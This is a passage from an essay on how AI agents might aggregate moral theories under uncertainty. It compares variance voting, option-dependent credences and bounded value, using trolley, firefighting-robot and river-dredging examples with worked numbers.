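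In the third test, which exposed a weakness of variance voting, Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action to the first problem, worth −300 to utilitarianism and −10 to deontology. Neither theory ever ranked it first, yet its presence often changed the agent's choice from flipping the switch to doing nothing. It widened utilitarianism's range of values more than deontology's, so utilitarianism's preference about the trolley counted for less after rescaling. If we apply the rescaling to one decision with ten people on the track, the agent flips the switch only when its credence in utilitarianism is above 50% without the doomsday action, or above about 77% with it. Adding the action did not change the choices made under Nash voting.

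So a disastrous plan that nobody would choose could still affect a river planner's decision if somebody listed it. Removing options that are bad under every theory would work in this grid, but Ecoffet and Lehman don't see how to extend that to harder cases. They also fixed the credences in advance and left for future work an agent that revises them from experience.

### Credences that vary with the option

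More recent work questions these methods' shared premise that a theory has the same credence for every option. Szabo and Modgil let the credence vary with how reliably the theory judges each option. In their example, a firefighting robot in a burning hospital under blockade can save either one patient or a stock of insulin that many people may need. Predicting how long the blockade will last takes more computing power than the robot has, so Szabo and Modgil lower utilitarianism's credence for the insulin option. With starting credences of 60% for utilitarianism and 40% for deontology, one of their formulas reduces utilitarianism's credence to 13% for saving the insulin and leaves it at 60% for saving the patient.

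The method can overrule a unanimous preference. In a second version of the example, one theory scores the insulin room 1 and the patient's room 0, and another scores them 4 and 3, so both prefer the insulin room. But the robot's credences in the two theories are 60% and 40% for the insulin room and 13% and 87% for the patient's room. The weighted averages are therefore 2.2 for the insulin room and 2.61 for the patient's room, and the robot goes to the patient. Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in every group reverses when the groups are combined, and argue that the reversal isn't necessarily a fault.

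For tail harms, this adjustment may go in the wrong direction. The proposal is that uncertainty about distant consequences should lower a theory's credence, but harms nobody has observed are among the most uncertain. Suppose a designer cuts hypothesis 3's probability to a tenth when judging full dredging, because no evidence bears on its prediction there. The planner would then dredge the channel even with hypothesis 4 gone.

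### Bounded value

Instead of rescaling every hypothesis, we could leave ordinary values alone and limit only the extremes. Suppose that no loss counts for more than L points and the planner maximises expected value. As long as L is at most 10,000, the three options score

$$A = 9.686 - 0.002L \qquad B = 5.896 - 0.001L \qquad C = 0$$

| Bound L | A: full dredging | B: partial works | C: no change | Choice |
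|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.69 | 4.90 | 0 | A |
| 3,000 | 3.69 | 2.90 | 0 | A |
| 5,000 | −0.31 | 0.90 | 0 | B |
| 10,000 | −10.31 | −4.10 | 0 | C |

The planner chooses partial works when L lies between about 3,790 and 5,896. Below that range, hypothesis 3's loss counts too little to prevent dredging, and above it, hypothesis 4's loss counts enough to prevent any works. This leaves more room for partial works than most of the probability thresholds did, and the choice doesn't depend on a tie-break.

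But there are many conceivable prohibitions like hypothesis 4, and their probabilities add up. If they have a combined probability of 1% instead of 0.1%, with the extra taken from hypothesis 1, partial works beat no change only when L is below about 584 and beat full dredging only when L is above about 3,754, so no bound satisfies both conditions. In general, a suitable L exists only if the far-fetched prohibitions together are less than about 1.6 times as probable as the real warning.

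The exact shape of the bound matters too. If a loss of x points counts as Lx/(L + x), which rises smoothly towards L, partial works would require L to be both above about 6,100 and below about 5,930, which is impossible.

The range also depends on the size of the project. For a river where every benefit is a tenth as large, it runs from about 379 to 590. A planner that keeps L at 5,000 for all rivers would leave this smaller one alone, because the expected loss of 5 points from hypothesis 4 still outweighs the 0.59 gained from partial works. So a fixed bound stops one hypothesis from dominating only in large projects.

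Kosonen notes that the standard axioms of expected utility theory, which many people accept as conditions of rational preference, imply some bound. The continuity axiom requires that if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, some mixture of X and Z with a small enough chance of X is worse than Y. A gamble X with infinite expected value violates this, because no mixture with any chance of X is worse than Y. But the axioms allow an arbitrarily high bound, and Kosonen points out that under a very high one, tiny probabilities of vast payoffs still dominate decisions.

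Her main objection is that if the value of an outcome is the sum of everyone's wellbeing, a bounded theory sometimes recommends a gamble that is better for nobody and worse for some. Suppose that a valley has 10,000 residents, L is 5,000, and each resident cares about her expected points. Under one plan, every resident loses 1 point for certain. Under another, there is a 40% chance that everyone loses 3 points and otherwise nobody loses anything, an expected loss of 1.2 each. Every resident should prefer the first plan. But its total loss of 10,000 counts as 5,000. The second plan's possible loss of 30,000 also counts as 5,000, and a 40% chance of it counts as 2,000, so the planner picks the second plan.

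The more people a disaster affects, the less each additional victim adds to its total disvalue, and near the bound each one adds almost nothing. This is one form of what Beckstead and Thomas call timidity.

MacAskill and colleagues mention two further problems, that bounded value makes decisions depend on the past and gives bizarre advice near the limit. If L is 5,000 and applies to the valley's total losses, then after a flood that causes 4,000 points of loss, only 1,000 points of any new loss can count. The planner would have chosen partial works before that flood, but afterwards dredges the whole channel because so little of another disaster's losses would count.
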